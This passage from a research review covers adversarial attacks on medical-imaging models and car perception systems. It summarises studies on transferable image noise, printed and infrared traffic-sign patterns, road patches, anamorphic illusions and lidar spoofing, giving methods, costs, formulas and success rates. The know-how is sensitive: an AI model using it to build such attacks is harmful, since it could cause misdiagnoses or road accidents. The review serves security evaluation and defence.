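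The budget of 16/255 is large for greyscale images, at about six times the amount of noise that Bortsova and colleagues could already see on chest X-rays. Keeping the noise in the background protects the diagnostic content, but noise may be easier to spot on a plain black border than on textured tissue. With a smaller budget of 4/255, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.43 on Qwen and from 0.48 to 0.33 on Gemini.

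Transfer also depended heavily on the largest of the four surrogates, which was trained on a public collection of two billion captioned images. Removing it cut the score on Gemini to 0.04, while removing any one of the others left a score between 0.15 and 0.31. The researchers also tried two simple defences, adding random noise to the image and passing it through ComDefend, which compresses and rebuilds it. Scores fell to about 0.51 on Qwen and 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision, so the defences weakened the attack but did not stop it.

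These studies attacked models on their own, not hospital systems. In a hospital, the altered file would have to pass through the hospital's own software, and a doctor might also read the image.

### Whether clinicians notice

Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate 30 images of each kind for MedFocusLeak and for two earlier attacks. MedFocusLeak averaged 3.94 for harm to the diagnosis, compared with 3.3 and 3.1 for the earlier attacks. It averaged 3.5 for image quality, compared with 1.5 and 3.1. The interns agreed closely with each other.

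On the quality scale, 5 means the altered image is indistinguishable from the original, and 3 means the changes are noticeable but the image is still readable. The average of 3.5 is closer to noticeable, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that the attack can deceive human experts, especially as the raters were interns who knew they were judging attacks. A better test would mix altered and clean images and ask experienced radiologists to pick out the altered ones during ordinary work.

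In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used a generative network to alter the parts of mammograms that matter for diagnosing breast cancer. The changes reversed their model's diagnosis in 69.1% of the cases it had first classified correctly. Five breast-imaging radiologists looked for the altered images, and each identified between 29% and 71% of them. This range suggests that a hospital cannot rely on any one radiologist to notice altered images.

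Unlike faint noise, this kind of attack can add or remove apparent signs of disease, so a doctor who doesn't notice the alteration may reach the same wrong diagnosis as the model. Bortsova and colleagues considered such attacks less likely, because the attacker needs a large training set and has little control over how realistic the result looks. When noise is in the background, the doctor can still see the lesion, and the harm depends on the doctor trusting the model's report. However, *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) focused a transferable attack on the lesion itself.

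### What a success rate leaves out

An attack's success rate does not measure how visible the changes to the image were. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, recorded the success rate and three measures of image change for each of 3,500 combinations of medical dataset, attack, budget, surrogate and target. One of these measures was structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast.

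The three measures of change agreed closely with one another but had almost no relation to success. Across all combinations, the correlation between success rate and SSIM was −0.11. For attacks that transferred between convolutional networks, increasing the budget sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, raised the success rate only from 75.5% to 79.0%. An almost invisible attack could therefore have the same success rate as an obvious one.

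That result is less surprising given that the researchers used ImageNet networks without training them on the medical tasks. They also counted every wrong label as a successful attack, and a network that has never learned to diagnose skin lesions will mislabel most of them at any budget. This may also explain the 100% success rate for transformers on one set of chest X-rays. A larger budget did strengthen attacks on models that had learned their task. In experiments by Bortsova and colleagues, raising it from about 1.3 to 7.6 colour steps reduced the AUC on tissue slides from 0.70 to 0.33 for a single-step attack.

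So the study by Curl and colleagues doesn't show that the size of a change is irrelevant to whether an attack works. Its recommendation to report how visible the changes are alongside the attack's success rate is still sound. In medicine, papers should also report the model's error rate on clean images.

### Access to hospital images

A transfer attack needs no access to the model, but the attacker still has to deliver the altered image to it. Hospitals usually keep scans in a central archive and move them between machines in a format called DICOM. To use faint noise, an attacker would have to obtain a particular patient's image, compute the changes and replace the original before the model processes it, or intercept the image on its way from the archive to the model. Either way, the attacker needs permission to change data, not just view it.

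Outsiders would normally have to break into a system before they could replace its images. But Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries, open to anyone without hacking tools. They add that when DICOM was created, its designers gave little thought to security. Outsiders could easily have read the exposed images, and perhaps collected data for a surrogate model, but the count does not show how many images they could have replaced.

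Insiders have a much easier task, and they are also the ones with the financial motives that Finlayson and colleagues describe. A clinic that submits images to an insurer's checking system already controls the files, as does a company that collects scans for its own drug trial, so neither needs access to anyone else's archive.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that scanners store a hash of each image at capture. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and in practice any later edit changes it. An insurer could then compare the submitted image's hash with the stored one and reject the image if they differ. This would catch noise that someone adds to the file, but not a patch that was there when the picture was taken, such as one an ophthalmologist had attached to the camera lens. Such a patch needs no digital access, though the researchers tested theirs only on digital images.

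Introducing such a check would take a long time because hospitals often run large proprietary systems that are expensive to change. In 2013, most American hospitals still classified diseases with a coding scheme from 1978, although its replacement had come out in 1990.

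## Traffic sign recognition in production cars

Many new cars read road signs with a front-facing camera and show the result on the dashboard. Attacking such a system requires no access to files or networks, since anyone can walk up to a road sign. But the attack is still difficult because the car sees the sign from changing distances and for only a few seconds, the manufacturer keeps the model secret, and later parts of the system can correct the model's mistakes. Researchers have tried printed attacks on academic sign-recognition models since 2017, but seldom on cars that people can buy.

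### From camera frame to dashboard

*Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) divides sign recognition into four stages: capturing an image, preprocessing it, finding the signs in it and classifying each one. A single neural network, called an object detector, usually handles the last two stages. For each video frame, it returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a label and a confidence score, and the system ignores boxes with low scores. One-stage detectors such as YOLO find and label objects in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain an object and then label them, which is slower but usually more accurate.

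A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames. It typically accepts a sign only after the detector has found it in several frames in a row, and drops it only after several misses in a row. The car then shows the sign to the driver, and a more automated car may also slow down or stop.

A hiding attack alters a real sign so that the car does not recognise it. An appearing attack makes the car report a sign where there is none, for example when it passes a poster that people take for an advertisement. An attacker can also make the car misread a sign and report, for example, the wrong speed limit.

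An attacker without access to the car's internal systems sees only what the dashboard shows, and must drive past a full-size printed sign for each query. Attackers therefore rely mostly on designing adversarial signs against a surrogate model and transferring them to the car. They usually use expectation over transformation (EOT) to help the signs work as the camera's view changes.

An attacker can put a few printed stickers on a sign or cover the whole sign with a printed poster. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) credits Eykholt and colleagues with the first study of how well sign classifiers withstand attack. Their method, RP2, used black-and-white stickers. Other attackers use light, shadow or the road surface, without touching the sign.

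### Speed-limit signs on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at the car-electronics company Harman described what they believed to be the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. They trained surrogate classifiers on photographs of German speed-limit signs, then altered pictures of signs until a surrogate classified them as showing a different limit.

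The researchers used domain knowledge to make the changes less obvious, restricting them to shades of grey, which made them look like wear or sun damage. Speed-limit signs have few colours, so a small red mark on the white background stands out, even though it may count as a smaller change than a pale grey mark that nobody notices.

The researchers expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer to an unknown system, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive. So they displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed the screen from various angles and distances, and tested the photographs on a second classifier with a different architecture. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the positions from which it read the clean sign correctly. The researchers printed some of these.

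The researchers then drove a production car around a track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the recognition system's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and those worked on almost every lap. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the car reported the wrong speed limit they had chosen, or if the recognition system froze for about a minute, an effect they had not expected. If the car showed nothing, they counted the attack as a failure, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response.

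The 40% success rate applies to signs that had passed two rounds of selection. A real attacker could select signs the same way, so the experiment shows that the attack was feasible on that car. But the average adversarial sign would have done much worse. The rate also can't be compared with success rates for hiding attacks, which aim for the "no reaction" result that Morgulis and colleagues counted as a failure.

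### Three hiding attacks on four cars

Later studies that tested a production car also used only one car model each, so it was unclear whether their attacks would work on others. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, reported the first large-scale measurement of such attacks. It covered four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States.

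The researchers chose RP2 and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. These were the only three published hiding attacks that had transferred to unknown models in the physical world, so they had the best chance of working on a car. The researchers made versions of each attack with two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They drove past each printed sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h) and counted the attack as a failure if the car displayed the sign correctly.

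Of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign type, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6%. The FTE paper had also reported success on a production car, but the new results show that this did not generalise to other models.

The two rates measure different things. The earlier papers mostly measured model-level success, counting the video frames in which a detector missed the sign. Wang and colleagues measured system-level success for the recognition system, counting the drives in which the car never displayed the sign. A detector that misses the sign in half the frames still has many chances to find it during one approach.

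### Spatial memorisation

Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a traffic sign in memory after it disappears from view. They showed four cars a stop sign for one second, hid it and waited 60 seconds. Three of the cars still had the sign stored. The researchers call this spatial memorisation. Once such a car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it has finished responding, which normally means until it has passed the sign.

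Remembering a detected sign is probably a sensible precaution, since a lorry may block the view of a stop sign that still applies. Because a single detection puts the sign into memory, a hiding attack has to work from the moment the sign becomes readable until the car passes it, while an appearing attack only has to work once.

The researchers turned this into two formulas for system-level success. Let $t$ be the shortest time for which the car must detect a sign in order to memorise it. At speed $v$, each stretch of road of length $vt$ gives the car one opportunity, so an approach of length $d$ gives it about $m=d/(vt)$ opportunities. Write $h_j$ for the probability that a hiding attack works at opportunity $j$, and $a_j$ for the same probability for an appearing attack. Then

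$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}h_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j)$$

SysHA is the probability that the sign stays hidden at every opportunity. SysAA is the probability that the false sign appears at least once. The table applies the formulas to an approach with ten opportunities and the same success rate at each.

| Success at each opportunity | Hiding succeeds overall | Appearing succeeds overall |
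|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost never | 65.1% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 34.9% | Almost always |
| 99% | 90.4% | Almost always |

If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 50%, the hiding attack has about a 0.001 probability of success ($0.5^{10}$), because it must succeed ten times in a row. The appearing attack needs only one success in ten attempts, so its probability of success is about 0.999.

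These figures assume that the opportunities are independent, which is unlikely on a real road because the print and lighting stay the same and successive frames look very similar. At the other extreme, where an attack works at either all ten opportunities or none, both kinds of attack would succeed 50% of the time. The true success rate is therefore between 0.1% and 50% for hiding and between 50% and 99.9% for appearing. If both attacks are equally likely to succeed at each opportunity, hiding can never be easier than appearing, whether or not the opportunities are independent.

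The order of an attack's successes and failures also matters. Suppose an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second half. The usual model-level measure gives 50% whether the attack hides a real sign or makes a fake one appear. On a car that stores the signs it detects, the hiding attack fails every time because the car has already stored the sign, while the appearing attack succeeds every time.

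Wang and colleagues used the new measures to reassess published attacks on academic models. White-box hiding attacks had an average model-level success rate of about 56%, which fell to about 7% under the new measures, while black-box hiding attacks averaged about 13%. The two new averages presumably cover different attacks, since full access cannot make an attacker weaker. One improvement to an attack had appeared to add more than 20 percentage points but added only one. Some comparisons also reversed, so that a paper's hiding attack could seem easier than its appearing attack by frame count but be much harder at the system level.

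According to the formulas, driving at 5 mph should also have made hiding the sign harder. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, compared with the two to five seconds that the researchers assume for normal driving. If a car had ten chances to detect the sign at road speed, it might have 50 in the slow test. If each chance were independent and the pattern worked 90% of the time, it would hide the sign throughout 0.5% of slow approaches and 34.9% of normal ones. But slow driving also reduces motion blur, which could help both the attacker's pattern and the detector.

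### What memorisation leaves unexplained

Memorisation alone cannot explain the low success rate. The one car that did not memorise signs resisted every attack, and both successful combinations were on a car that did memorise them. If memorisation were the main obstacle, the car without it should have been easier to attack. However, a single car is a poor comparison group, because it may also have had an unusually good detector.

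The scoring may have made the cars look more alike than they were. If a single correct display counts as a failed attack, the attacker must hide the sign throughout the approach, even on a car that immediately drops the sign from memory.

To succeed in three out of three runs on a car with memory, a pattern must hide the sign almost all the time. If the detector has ten independent opportunities to see the sign in each run, the pattern would need about a 98% chance of hiding it each time to have an even chance of three successes. The detector in that car was therefore extremely vulnerable to those two patterns. Wang and colleagues conclude that some commercial systems are more vulnerable to transferred attacks than the academic models.

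A more likely reason for most of the failures is that the patterns did not transfer to the cars' detectors. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how badly sign attacks can transfer. The team tested ready-made patterns from the SIB researchers, designed to make a false stop sign appear, on eight detectors in simulated scenes. The patterns worked in 98.6% of images on YOLOv3, the surrogate used to make them, in 20.4% on Faster R-CNN, and in less than 7% on each of the other six. Memory could only have helped an attack that makes a sign appear, so the low rates come entirely from the models. Commercial detectors may differ from YOLOv3 even more than other academic detectors do, because manufacturers train them on private data.

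To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to record the detector's output frame by frame from inside the car. The recording would show whether the detector occasionally missed the sign, in which case memory defeated the attack, or never missed it.

Three runs are too few to reliably estimate the success rate of any one combination. A pattern that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. The total is more informative, since 28 failures out of 30 would be extremely unlikely if the typical pattern worked half the time. If each combination counts as one independent trial, two successes in 30 give a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 22%. This interval is too narrow, because several combinations share the same car and the same detector. With only four cars, one more vulnerable model could have changed the overall rate considerably.

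Wang and colleagues informed the companies and kept the results anonymous. They named five car models but had tested only four, including the fifth as a decoy. This protects owners of the vulnerable car, but other researchers would have to test all five models to repeat the measurement. Outsiders also cannot check whether the vulnerable car has anything in common with the one in the FTE paper.

### Model errors in the full driving system

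An automated car does more with a sign than display it. Several of the same researchers had already studied the later steps in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo et al., 2023), which simulated a self-driving car approaching a stop sign and counted an attack as successful only if the car drove past the stop line.

First, they printed full-size stop signs with RP2, SIB and FTE patterns and filmed them outdoors from 45 m down to 4 m. They placed each sign at the roadside, whereas earlier researchers had driven straight at the sign. They then ran four detectors on the videos and recorded how often each found the sign in each of nine distance bands. In the simulator, they randomly deleted the sign from the car's detections to match the rates they had measured. The rest of the system then tracked the sign, planned the route and controlled the brakes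 as usual.

The five pairings of attack and detector had an average model-level success rate of about 45%, and the best reached 71.2%. None caused a violation in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The attacks worked mainly at long distances, where the car did not yet need to react. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 m to brake. Between 15 and 20 m, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames under one of the SIB attacks. The tracker dropped a sign only after several consecutive misses, so the car was still tracking the sign when it had to start braking.

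The attack also accounts for very little of the 71.2%. That figure is for RP2 against YOLOv2, an old detector that never detected even the unaltered sign beyond 20 m. Five of the nine distance bands lie beyond 20 m, and the average counts almost every frame in them as a successful attack. The same calculation would give an unaltered sign a "success rate" of 66.4%.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole system. Earlier attacks using EOT sampled all sign sizes equally, but a moving car records more frames of a sign while it is small in the image. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears in the image with width $s=fL/D$, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. This width grows slowly when the sign is far away and quickly when it is near, so at constant speed the number of frames at each size is proportional to $1/s^2$. The camera therefore records about four times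 as many frames of the sign at 50 pixels wide as at 100 pixels wide. The researchers weighted the sizes accordingly and limited the optimisation to the distances between where the detector can first find the sign and where the car must start braking.

| Attack and detector | Model-level success, original | Model-level success, redesigned | Stop-line violations, original | Stop-line violations, redesigned |
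|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 0% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

*Source: Wang and colleagues. Each violation rate comes from ten simulated runs. The result at 25 mph on YOLOv5 required a further adjustment to the attack.*

Model-level success rose by 17 to 21 percentage points, while violations rose by about 70 points on average. The two changes to the attack raised violations by only about 20 and 28 points when made separately. The original attacks therefore failed partly because their designers had optimised them for the wrong distances, which a better-informed attacker can correct. However, these were white-box attacks, made with the same detectors that the simulated car used. An attacker facing a production car would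 still need the attack to transfer to that car's system.

The original attacks' zero success rates also depend on the simulated car's settings. Across three trackers and two braking strengths at 35 mph, the original FTE attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average. It succeeded only with gentle braking, when the car needs about 36 m to stop, compared with about 20 m under hard braking, and must therefore recognise the sign earlier. Another original attack, a printed T-shirt that hides a pedestrian from the detector, led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, so model-level errors do not always disappear in the full system.

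The simulation deleted detections independently, which may have made the original attacks look weaker than they are. If a detector misses 60% of frames at random, the chance that it will miss any particular six in a row is less than 5%. On a real road, neighbouring frames are so similar that misses would probably come in clusters, and consecutive misses make a tracker drop a sign. The same assumption of independence affects the memorisation formulas. The simulated trackers dropped a sign after five to 40 missed frames, which is at most two seconds at 20 frames a second. A production car that keeps a sign in memory for a minute would be much harder to fool in this way.

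*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites these results as a reason for closed-loop tests on real hardware. In such a test, the car's response changes what its camera captures next, as it does on the road.

### Making false signs appear on production cars

If a car with memory needs to detect a sign only once, appearing attacks should succeed more often than hiding attacks. Ma and colleagues tested an appearing attack called DiffSign on two unnamed production cars. DiffSign uses a diffusion model, which generates images from text descriptions, and adjusts the image until YOLOv5 detects the chosen sign in it. A score from CLIP keeps the image close to a harmless description, such as a piece of street art.

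The researchers printed the images as posters and drove past each one ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either straight ahead or to one side. After each run, they moved the car away so that the sign would not stay in its memory. A person in the back seat watched the displays. In 97% of runs, the car showed the false sign, which was either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing.

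The contrast with 6.67% for hiding attacks fits the formulas, but the attacks differ in more than memory. DiffSign also transfers unusually well, with an average success rate of 82.7% across eight detectors in simulated scenes with a false stop sign, compared with 17.0% for the SIB patterns. The studies also used different cars and signs. Testing hiding and appearing attacks of similar strength on the same cars would better show how much memory matters.

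Some system-level claims go beyond what was measured. Outdoors at night, DiffSign's false stop sign worked in only 47.8% of video frames. Ma and colleagues argue that memorisation would raise this to 100% on a car, but they tested cars only in daylight and never with a false stop sign.

The tests on production cars measured only the dashboard display, where a false sign may appear without affecting the driving. In a simulation of a self-driving car, DiffSign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs, while the earlier attacks caused none. The simulated car recognised the older patterns only from nearby, when it was too late to react. An appearing attack may need just one detection to put a false sign on the display, but it needs an early one to make a car stop.

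*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions how much a hidden stop sign matters. Detectors are imperfect and real signs are sometimes missing, so designers must make a self-driving car handle a missed sign safely anyway. A hidden sign therefore does not necessarily lead to a crash. This argument applies less well to false signs, since a car that obeys a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision. An attentive driver could override the car, but might have little time to do so.

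The posters did not usually fool people. In a survey of 121 participants, 21% thought that a DiffSign image contained a real sign, and 41% thought that the image was likely to appear in everyday life. A second experiment suggests that people rely mainly on the word on a stop sign, while the detector relies more on the shape and colour. When the researchers removed the text from the description of the sign, only 19% of people recognised the resulting image as a stop sign, but the detector did so in 82% of cases. Removing the shape lowered the detector's rate to 62%, and removing the colour lowered it to 69%.

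Existing defences had difficulty separating these posters from real signs. One, NutNet, reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of real signs. Another, NAPGuard, kept 97% of real signs but let 83% of attacks through. Ma and colleagues suggest making detectors rely more on a sign's text. An attacker would then have to put readable text on the poster, and people would be more likely to notice the poster.

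## Shadows, light and road surfaces in driving

Attackers can use things that drivers expect to see, such as a shadow, a stain on the road or a painted marking. They can also use light that a camera records but people cannot see. These attacks are harder to notice than a sticker or poster, which stays on a sign where anyone can see it and take it down. However, they depend on the weather and the time of day, and those that use a beam of light need accurate aim.

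### Shadows on signs

A shadow darkens part of a sign without changing its text or symbols. People make allowances for shadows without thinking. A classifier receives only colour values, and the edge of a shadow can change its answer much as an extra line on the sign would. In a simple model of the attack, $S$ is the shaded area and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1:

$$x'_i=\begin{cases}\gamma x_i & \text{inside } S\\ x_i & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

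The attacker can choose only the shape and position of $S$. A triangle takes six numbers, two for each corner, whereas setting every colour value in a 224×224 image separately would take 150,528. With so few numbers, an attacker who sees the model's scores can search by trial and error. The attacker then casts the chosen shadow by placing an object between the sun and the sign.

In *Shadows Can Be Dangerous* (2022), Zhong and colleagues used shadows to attack sign classifiers. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues note in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026) that this method assumes a single source of visible light. Outdoors, light from the sky and nearby surfaces also reaches the shaded area, so a shadow's darkness varies with the weather. They add that attacks imitating shadows, snow or wear are often easy to spot because the patterns look unnatural.

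Timing and weather also limit shadow attacks. The sun moves up to 15 degrees an hour, so the shadow of an object one metre in front of a sign can shift by about 27 cm in an hour, a large part of the sign's width. Thick cloud removes the shadow.

### Patches and pictures on the road

Automated lane centring keeps a car in the middle of its lane. Many times a second, a network estimates the lane's position from the camera image and a controller turns the wheel accordingly. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato and colleagues (2021) designed a road patch that looks like dirt but makes the network estimate the lane's position incorrectly. Drivers see stains and repairs on roads every day, so they have no reason to react to the patch.

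Unlike a sign attack, this attack involves feedback. Once the car turns slightly, its camera sees the patch from a new position, so the attacker has to predict the car's path while designing the patch. Small errors also add up. At 100 km/h, a car heading two degrees off course moves sideways by about a metre every second, so in a typical lane it would start to cross the line after roughly one second.

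Lane centring relies on the driver to take over when it fails, but *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* reports that the patches caused lane departures within a driver's reaction time. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on autonomous vehicle perception, lists the test setting as OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistant, and a public collection of recorded drives.

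A picture on the road can also imitate an obstacle. Street artists paint stretched pictures that look three-dimensional from one position, a technique called anamorphic art. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, used it to make detectors report a car on an empty road. If the camera is at height $H$ and the false object should appear $h$ tall at distance $d$, similar triangles give the length of the painting along the road:

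$$L=\frac{d\,h}{H-h}$$

For a camera 1.5 m above the road and an object 0.5 m tall at 8 m, the painting is 4 m long. The length grows rapidly as $h$ approaches $H$. A life-size car 1.45 m tall at the same distance would need a painting 232 m long, so the illusion has to be much smaller than a real car. Shuvo and Hossain say that people see ordinary road markings, which may be true of someone on the pavement. But the driver would see much the same illusion as the camera, because the driver's eyes are close to it.

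They designed the pictures using YOLOv2 and tested them on four other detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator. The pictures began to work less than 10 m away and succeeded in every frame by about 7 m, at speeds from 20 to 50 mph. Averaged over distances from 3 to 9 m, the success rate was 71% in sunny or cloudy weather, 63% at night and 56% in rain. It also varied by detector, from 71% on Faster R-CNN to 27% on RetinaNet.

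At 30 to 40 mph, a car that first detects the false obstacle 8 m ahead has 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to respond. Shuvo and Hossain argue that it would brake hard and might be hit from behind. But their success rates count detector errors in single frames, and a tracker that waits for several detections in a row would use up part of that time before the car braked. The simulation also doesn't model how well paint on rough asphalt reproduces the picture.

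### Projected and infrared light

A projector can put any picture on a sign or road and leaves no trace once the attacker switches it off. However, daylight makes the picture fainter, so the attack works best in the dark, when people can also see the picture most easily. Some researchers have tried showing the picture too briefly for people to notice.

Infrared light avoids this problem because camera sensors respond to wavelengths slightly longer than those people can see. A filter in front of the sensor can block infrared. Khan and colleagues write that car cameras have such filters, so an attacker would need a much more powerful light source. But Zimmer and colleagues write that many manufacturers leave them out, because filters cost money, weaken the camera in low light and make lane markings harder to detect. Cars probably differ in whether their cameras have filters. Zimmer and colleagues'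 attack assumes a camera without one.

Their method shines an infrared lamp at a sign through a transparent film printed with opaque squares. The camera records a reddish tint where the light reaches the sign and normal colours where a square blocks it, while people see an ordinary sign. The equipment costs less than $50, compared with thousands of dollars for earlier attacks with infrared lasers. For each colour channel $c$, the altered image is

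$$x'_c=x_c+(1-P)\,\rho_c\,x_{\text{red}}$$

where $P$ is 1 behind a square and 0 elsewhere, and $x_{\text{red}}$ is the pixel's red value without the lamp. The number $\rho_c$ measures how strongly the lamp affects that channel. If it is 0.5 for red, a red value of 120 rises to 180. Because the lamp's power is fixed, $\rho_c$ falls as the surroundings get brighter.

The attacker chooses only the positions of the squares. Like the Square Attack, the search makes random changes and keeps those that improve the scores, moving fewer squares at a time as it goes on. In the dark, the search took 128 queries on average to find a pattern that makes a speed limit look like the lowest limit.

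The table shows how success depends on the brightness at the sign's surface, measured in lux. These are model-level results from digital simulation.

| Brightness | Speed limit read as the lowest limit | Stop sign read as a speed limit | Any wrong sign | Sign not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 96.1% | 76.4% | 95.1% | 100% |
| 2,000 lux | 92.5% | 69.2% | 93.6% | 100% |
| 3,000 lux | 81.4% | 57.2% | 89.0% | 99.2% |
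| 4,000 lux | 41.1% | 15.1% | 67.9% | 95.4% |
| 5,000 lux | 4.7% | 1.3% | 28.6% | 84.5% |

*Source: Zimmer and colleagues. The first three columns of results are for a small classifier trained on German signs, and the last is for the detector YOLOv8.*

An overcast day can be as dim as 1,000 lux, but ordinary daylight often exceeds 10,000 lux. With the equipment tested, the attack is therefore mainly a risk at night, at dusk or under heavy cloud. Headlights did not noticeably weaken it, because European rules limit how much of their light reaches the height of a sign.

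Part of the success comes from simply disturbing the sign's appearance. In a separate comparison in the dark, squares in random positions changed the classifier's output in 45% of images on average, compared with 91% after the search. They also hid the sign from a detector in 67% of images, compared with 98% after the search. Making the model output one particular false sign is a better test of what the search adds.

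### Infrared tests with real cameras

Zimmer and colleagues then tested ten patterns for each kind of attack in a basement and a parking lot, both at about 1,000 lux. With a stationary camera, every pattern worked indoors, and eight to ten of the ten patterns for each attack worked outdoors. When they varied the camera's position between 4 and 9 m from the sign, success fell to 50% at the worst point. They tested hiding attacks only from 7 m outwards, because their detector had been trained mainly on small, distant signs.

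They also drove towards the sign from 30 m away. At 30 km/h, the classifier labelled a speed limit sign as the lowest speed limit in 98% of frames and a stop sign as a speed limit in 84.5%. The detector missed the sign in 85.7% of frames. They did not try higher speeds, for safety reasons.

If a car keeps detected signs in memory, an attack has to hide the sign every time the car could detect it. An attack that succeeds on 85.7% of frames would do this only about 21% of the time over an approach with ten independent chances of detection. An attack that makes a car read a stop sign as a speed limit faces a similar problem.

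In digital transfer tests, patterns made using one of four classifiers caused another to misclassify 56% to 77% of images. Patterns designed to prevent detection transferred between two detectors about 93% of the time. Neither result shows whether an attacker could make an unknown model report a sign of the attacker's choice.

The researchers also proposed a defence that counts the separate shapes an image-segmentation model finds on a sign, because the squares add many edges. The defence missed about 2% of attacks when the camera stood still but 25% from a moving car, where many signs were small in the image. None of these patterns was designed to evade the defence, and an attacker could create fewer shapes by using fewer squares. In the digital tests at 2,000 lux, cutting the number of squares to a twelfth reduced the rate of wrong answers only from 94% to 87%.

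### False and missing points in lidar scans

Lidar measures distance by firing short laser pulses and timing their echoes. Each echo becomes a point in a three-dimensional scan, and a detector looks for groups of points shaped like cars or people. An echo that arrives after time $t$ comes from a distance

$$D=\frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An object 20 m away returns an echo after about 133 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

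An attacker can fire a laser at a lidar sensor so that it records the attacker's pulses as echoes of its own. To add a false car, the attacker must create many points in a plausible shape, and a timing error of one nanosecond moves a point by 15 cm. The attacker must also keep the beam on the small sensor while the vehicle carrying it moves. To remove a real object, the attacker tries to make the sensor record false pulses in place of the true echoes, so that the object's points vanish or scatter.

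Adding an object is easiest if the sensor fires at regular intervals, as older models did. Many newer lidars vary the interval at random or mark their pulses to identify their own echoes. If the firing time varies unpredictably by 100 nanoseconds, a false point could land anywhere along a 15 m stretch, and a group of such points would no longer look like a car.

Sato and colleagues (NDSS 2024) studied older and newer lidars and showed that attackers do not have all the abilities against newer sensors that earlier researchers had assumed. Random pulse timing protects better against false objects than against missing ones, because an attacker may only need to scatter an object's points to erase it.

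Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies, eight of which involve laser or electromagnetic signals that inject lidar points. They found that lidar attacks usually assume full knowledge of the detection model, whereas black-box attacks mostly target cameras. Many experiments add the points to recorded scans in software. These tests show whether the detector would accept the points, but not whether a laser could produce them on a working sensor.

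### Why sensor fusion does not always help

Engineers usually defend against attacks on one sensor by combining several, which they call sensor fusion. In early fusion, the car aligns raw or lightly processed data from its cameras, lidar and radar and passes it to one model. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and the car matches the results, for example by checking whether a lidar detection and a camera detection overlap when both are drawn on the same image.

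Suppose an attack makes each of two sensors miss a real object 10% of the time, or report a false one 10% of the time, and the errors are independent. The result depends on how the car combines the sensors' outputs.

| Rule | Misses a real object | Accepts a false object |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 1% | 19% |
| Both sensors must agree | 19% | 1% |

Each rule makes one kind of error less likely and the other more likely. If the sensors always fail together, the 1% figures rise to 10%, and the second sensor adds no protection.

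Sensor fusion also helps only when another sensor can check what the attacker has altered. Lidar should help against anamorphic pictures, because it would show a flat road where a painting looks like a car. But lidar generally cannot read the number on a speed-limit sign, so it offers little protection against a shadow or infrared pattern on the sign. A digital map can provide the expected limit, though Zimmer and colleagues point out that maps are often missing or out of date on new roads and around construction sites.

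Some attacks keep the sensors in agreement. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly. In the "frustum attack", which Khan and colleagues credit to Hallyburton and colleagues (2022), the attacker places false lidar points along the camera's line of sight to a real object. The camera image then appears consistent with an object at the wrong distance, even though nobody has tampered with the camera. The review also describes physical objects, designed by Zhu and colleagues (2024), that disturb camera, lidar and radar at once.

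A model may also rely so heavily on one sensor that the others can't compensate. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving models that combine cameras with other sensors. The attacks altered only the camera images, using blur, coloured stripes that imitate electromagnetic interference, or faint noise that creates ghost objects. In the worst case, the driving score fell by 99% on a 1,130 m route in CARLA.

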